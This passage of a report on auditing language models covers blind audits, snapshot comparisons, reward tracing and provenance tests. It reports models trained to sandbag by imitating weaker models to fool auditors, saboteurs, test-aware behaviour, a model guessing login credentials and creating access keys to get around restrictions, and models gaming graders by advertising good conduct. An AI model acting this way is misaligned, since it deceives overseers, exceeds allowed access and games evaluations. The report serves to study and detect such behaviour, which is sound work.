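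The harmless models had deliberately confusing habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The missed sandbagger had learned to imitate a weaker model closely, so its mistakes looked genuine. The auditors could compare the five suspects with Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model they knew to be harmless, but not with each other. Such a reference model helps little when a suspect deliberately imitates a weaker model.

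Training the sandbaggers on just one correct answer restored their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, though it is less reliable as a way to detect it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later audit at Anthropic that went much better. The team made three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. A researcher using an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which probably explains much of the difference from the sandbagging audit.

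On its own, the agent would have caught only one of the three. It had collected clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but summaries of about 2,100 conversations left them out. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The harmless models also behaved noticeably worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who compared all five models with it might have concluded that all five were saboteurs. The harmless models were the better comparison because they too were fine-tuned versions of Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic.

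### How well planted behaviours represent unplanned ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than unplanned ones. Minder and colleagues warned that training on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces. The AuditBench researchers make the same point about their own models, and say that problems in real models may emerge more diffusely. Most of their models also have a single planted behaviour that is simple enough to describe in a sentence.

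In other respects the audits may be too hard. Developers do not normally train a model to deny its habits, and few try to fool auditors. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so auditors could not catch the models planning it in their written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being directly trained to might reveal its plan there, though it might also adapt to the auditors' methods.

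Planted behaviours can also be weak. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B and found that only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly more than the original Qwen did. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the auditing method may not be the reason.

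Google DeepMind's diffing agent failed to find that a version of Gemma assumed its user was a woman. The team blames the test model, arguing that such models come with many other differences, some more noticeable than the intended one. This is a fair criticism of how the audit was scored, since the agent did find real differences, but it is less convincing as a defence of the agent. Ordinary fine-tuning has side effects too, and an auditor has to find the important changes among them.

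Kane and colleagues offer some evidence that a method tested on planted behaviours can work on unplanned ones. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small, random share of the trainable weights. They then divide the strength of the resulting behaviour by its strength after fine-tuning all of those weights. A model that already has a hidden tendency should need fewer weight updates to express it, so its ratio should be higher than that of a model without the tendency.

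This distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen. It also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code, although nobody is known to have planted this behaviour. With 5% of the adapter's weights, the ratio was 0.64 for these false claims and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model. However, the auditor must suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

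These audits are a poor test of whether anyone can infer a reward. The AuditBench agent had to name a behaviour, and none of the models it examined had been trained by reinforcement learning. The original Haiku model was trained that way, and its auditors had to find an aim, but the researchers had first taught it about reward models with thousands of words of explanation. Nobody knew that the recipe model's reward favoured length, so no document in its training data would mention it. A blind audit of such a model would need the behaviour to come from training on a reward with a flaw nobody had noticed.

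## Released models and undisclosed fine-tuning

Developers and outsiders have both found changes in released models that nobody planted for an audit. But in the clearest cases, developers traced an unexpected habit to a reward by using training records that outsiders did not have.

### Anthropic's comparisons of its own snapshots

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports on the model's safety tests. It compares the finished model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on others, which gave them a common set of features. They measured which features had become more active on eight sets of text. The table shows the largest increase for some of these sets.

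| Text | Feature that rose most |
|---|---|
| Invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave | Fake or suspicious content |
| Situations that offer a chance to blackmail someone | Machine-generated text |
| Conversations that test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) | Explanatory and technical language |
| Random chat questions | The beginning of a user's question |
| Pretraining documents | Little change in any feature |

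The last two rows are controls, which suggest that the model had not simply begun to treat all text as fake. Anthropic concluded that the model had become more aware of being tested. In the first row, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested cannot explain the increase. But these prompts closely resembled situations used in training, so the model had probably practised recognising them.

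The researchers also checked this conclusion by amplifying the difference between the logits of Sonnet 4.5 and those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model pointed out more often, and often earlier, that a situation was a test. It was also blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this bluntness to training against sycophancy.

The other check suppressed directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent tests or fiction. Before this change, Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested in over 80% of 100 tempting situations and misbehaved in none. When the directions were suppressed, its most common failure was going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. Awareness of testing therefore seems to affect behaviour, but this does not show that any reward favoured that awareness. The model could have learned to recognise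 tests as a by-product of being rewarded for behaving well in them.

Later comparisons revealed changes that were harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that features for storytelling became more active in three sets of situations that tempt the model to misbehave. The model may have increasingly treated these situations as fiction, but Anthropic says the significance is unclear. On requests to deceive users, features for prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a model's input to override its real ones) became more active. The model may have learned to refuse such requests by treating them as prompt injections. If so, rewarding it for refusing to deceive users taught it to refuse requests that resemble injections, and it might not refuse a deceptive request that doesn't resemble one.

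Researchers inspected by hand the features that changed most between several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that features for uncertainty and factual accuracy rose on tasks that test whether it admits to not knowing something. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims rose on tests of sycophancy. Anthropic considers many of the changes consistent with the improvements it intended, but this connection was easy to make because it already knew that it had trained the model to be honest.

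A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across a wide range of tests, and Anthropic offers no explanation. In a separate behavioural audit, however, Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.5. These results do not contradict each other, because the two comparisons have different starting points, but the feature alone would be poor evidence that training had rewarded spiritual talk.

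Anthropic tried to connect features to changes in behaviour more directly with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), researchers collected transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and post-trained models continue from there. The post-trained model was more likely than the pretrained model to cheat on tasks or do more than the user wanted, but modestly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

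The researchers could not attribute these changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and the features whose activity changed most were not clearly the ones with the largest effects. A feature's label could also be misleading. Strengthening a feature labelled as unsafe and risky code made the model less likely to search for login credentials, because it refused the task as unsafe.

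Searching the training data for phrases or commands from the misbehaviour was simpler and sometimes worked better. In some cases, the researchers found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

### From an odd habit to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No drop in test scores drew attention to the change. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out.

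The first useful clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. If both figures describe the same set of responses, the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt told the model to use language playfully, so an investigator might reasonably have blamed the prompt and stopped there.

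OpenAI instead looked at the rewards. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained words such as "goblin" with responses that did not. One reward, designed for the Nerdy personality, favoured responses with such words. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, in 76.2% of the datasets this reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them.

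Comparing responses to the same problem keeps differences in reward between problems from looking like a preference for goblins. The result is still a correlation, since responses with goblins might also have been more playful in other ways. But it is much more direct evidence about the reward than an outsider could get by counting words.

The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only within it. OpenAI explains that later training can spread a rewarded style. An outsider who compared two models with the Nerdy setting off might therefore have found the goblins without suspecting a reward tied to that setting. The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

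Anthropic found another faulty reward by starting with the training instead of the finished model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes reinforcement learning on computer-use tasks. Some tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompt did not include suitable credentials. This encouraged the model to guess common ones, such as "admin" and "admin123", or even to create new access keys.

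The researchers noticed the problem while reading transcripts during training. They then built a test from tasks that had not shown it. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials in every attempt, and in about 20% of attempts it took more serious steps to get around the restrictions.

Comparing Mythos 5.1 with its predecessors would not have revealed the guessing, because every released Claude model in the test guessed in every attempt. For the same reason, the test is weak evidence that this training run caused the guessing. The evidence that training rewarded guessing came from the training tasks. Anthropic then audited all of its computer-use tasks, found that about half encouraged or allowed some kind of cheating, and temporarily removed those tasks from future training.

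An experiment on a version of the previous model, Mythos 5, comes closer to linking an internal change with a reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded, even when its text did not mention a grader. The researchers found these signs mainly with a network that describes activations in words, and did not find them with sparse autoencoders. The signs became more common during training, mostly in coding tasks where the model could exploit another model's grading.

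When the researchers suppressed activation directions associated with being graded, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward on the same tasks also fell, which suggests that the grader rewarded at least some of these habits.

The explanation is still incomplete. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness of grading fell only modestly. Something else about the training prompts must also have encouraged the habits. The version they studied also differed from the released model in important ways.

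### Describing differences from text alone

An outsider can start by sending the same prompts to two models and looking for patterns in the answers. Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of automating this:

- In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The method then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".
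- In the second, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes both sets of answers. The method picks the features whose frequency differs most and turns them into similar hypotheses.

Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being investigated. Both generated hypotheses from the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 others. For each pair of answers, a language model judged whether the hypothesised behaviour was present and, if so, which model showed it more. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the behaviour was present, and accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis was right about which model showed it more.

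Earlier work had used one score that combined how often a hypothesis applies with how often it is right when it does. This can hide a large difference in quality. Suppose one hypothesis describes a rare but reliable difference, so it applies to only 17 of the 500 pairs but is always right. Its net score, the share of all pairs it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, is 17/500, or 3.4%. A hypothesis that applies to every pair but is right only 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, also scores 3.4% (51.7% minus 48.3%).

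The researchers also had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, and they recorded how many hypotheses the judge accepted on the original data. The two methods produced hypotheses of similar accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model method's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them.

Both methods detected harmful advice from a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis describing it was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. An auditor looking for the most frequent change could easily have concluded that the fine-tuning was meant to shorten answers.

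Like Google DeepMind's agent, both methods missed that a fine-tuned version of Gemma assumed its user was a woman, and instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning. A later search showed that the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts, few of which called for it.

The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. Google had not documented these changes, and the text alone does not show whether a reward, new examples or something else caused them.

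### Testing whether a served model has been altered

Sometimes an investigator only wants to know whether a service is running the model it advertises. A company that hosts an open model may, without telling users, compress it to save money, add a watermark or fine-tune it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to detect such changes, with the null hypothesis that the service and a trusted copy of the model produce responses with the same probabilities.

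The test uses a measure of similarity between two responses to the same prompt, k, which counts the positions at which they match. If y and y′ are responses from the service, and z and z′ are responses from the trusted copy, the statistic is

MMD² = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if the two sources produce the same responses equally often. Suppose the only possible answers to a prompt are "A" and "B", the trusted copy chooses each half the time, and the service chooses "A" 80% of the time. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.68, two from the trusted copy with probability 0.5, and one from each also with probability 0.5. The statistic is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

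Real samples would give a value slightly different from zero even if the models were identical. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the tester can pool the responses, repeatedly divide them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic each time. If the original value is larger than nearly all the recalculated values, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, so it typically detected an alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 produced different output distributions from the weights Meta had released. Undisclosed fine-tuning could explain these differences, but so could compression or a software difference.

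Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an alteration that such a test would struggle to detect. When the model launched in June 2026, a safeguard made it less effective at helping people build advanced AI models. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's original statement that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". *Behold Mythos!* says the possible methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's activations and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic announced the safeguard publicly, but users would not know when it was affecting their answers.

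A two-sample test on recipes or poems would not detect the safeguard, because it applied only to certain requests. Even with the right prompts, an outsider would need responses from an unrestricted copy for comparison, and only Anthropic had one. A weakened answer might also look like an ordinary mistake. Two days after the launch, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with one that passes such requests to an Opus model.

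### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer may also fine-tune somebody else's model and present the result as its own. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) shows how an investigator with both sets of weights can test the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights.

The first test checks whether two models' hidden units are in the same order, as they normally are when one model was fine-tuned from the other but not when the two were trained independently. The investigator measures how similar the models are, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar to the other model as the original was, the p-value is 1/1,000.

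This calculation holds whatever data the models learned from, so two developers would not fail the test just because they trained on the same web pages. Across 210 pairs of open models, the test correctly identified every related pair. But a dishonest developer could defeat it by shuffling the units before release, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that first matches units by their activations. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but it works on models with different architectures and can locate the parts they share.

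Investigators who can only query the models need a different null hypothesis. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) count how often a suspect model and its alleged parent choose the same next token. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the alleged parent no more often than an unrelated model does. If the suspect agrees 60% of the time and several unrelated models agree about 40% of the time, descent is a plausible explanation.

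On collections totalling more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of all descendants, and 90–95% of the models it identified as descendants were correctly identified. A poor choice of unrelated models for comparison would make ordinary similarity look suspicious. Training a model on the alleged parent's answers could also increase agreement between the two, even if no weights were copied.

A developer that shuffled its training data at random and recorded the order has a more specific way to test whether another model descends from its own. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) describes this test, which relies on language models' tendency to memorize recent training text better than earlier text. In an independently trained model, the probability assigned to each passage should be unrelated to the passage's place in the order,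 so a correlation is strong evidence of descent. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The score ranked second. Meta attributed it to an "experimental chat version" in the announcement, and described the tested model as optimised for conversation in a note on its website. The weights it released for download were for a different version.

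LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could examine the answers, and added the downloadable version to the ranking. TechCrunch reported that this version initially ranked 32nd.

Meta confirmed that the two versions differed, so no statistical test was needed to show it. The dispute was over whether Meta had disclosed the difference clearly enough. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, also denied a rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. The change in rank is no evidence for that rumour, because LMArena ranks models by people's votes and has no fixed answers to memorise.

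Meta stated the broad purpose of the customisation, but its details are unclear. Users noticed that the LMArena version wrote long answers with many emoji, but this style too could have come from either training with a reward or training by imitation.

### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed on GitHub that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. The group computed a "fingerprint" for each model from how widely the weights in the attention matrices vary in each layer, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two.

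Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had based the model on further training of another manufacturer's model, Reuters reported. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code from other models and said it had followed the licences. Copyright notices naming the Qwen team in Pangu's code are therefore evidence that Huawei reused code, but they do not show that it reused weights.

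Critics of the fingerprint, including Pangu developers, objected that it also gave high correlations for models from different companies that nobody had accused of copying. This is a serious problem for the claim, because similar design and training methods could easily produce similar trends across layers in unrelated models. For example, if one model's weights have spreads of 1, 2, 3 and 5 in successive layers and another's have spreads of 2, 4, 5 and 9, the correlation is 0.99, but only because both rise with depth.

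HonestAGI needed to show how often independently trained models of similar design reach 0.927. Without that comparison, readers cannot treat the number as a probability of copying. This criticism does not prove that Huawei trained the model from scratch. Both models' weights were public, so a test that matches their hidden units would be better evidence than the fingerprint.

### What European law requires developers to disclose

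The EU's AI Act requires providers to document some of the information that these investigators were trying to infer, though much of it does not become public. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation about training and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. This documentation must include the training methods, the data, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

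Providers must publish a summary of the content used for training, but it need not describe any reward. They must also give companies that build products on a model some information about its capabilities and limits. Providers of free and open-source models must still publish the summary, but they do not have to inform these companies or prepare technical documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

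A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company that fine-tuned a chat model on 20,000 recipes would fall far below that threshold, so it would not have to document its reward under these rules, even though the reward changed how the model answers every request for a recipe.

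A two-sample test or a test of descent can show that someone altered a model, but not what the developer meant the alteration to do. The documentation should give a regulator that information. But even an accurate statement may leave out what training rewarded. Before its investigation, OpenAI could honestly have written that it was training the Nerdy personality to be playful, and it would have had no reason to mention goblins.
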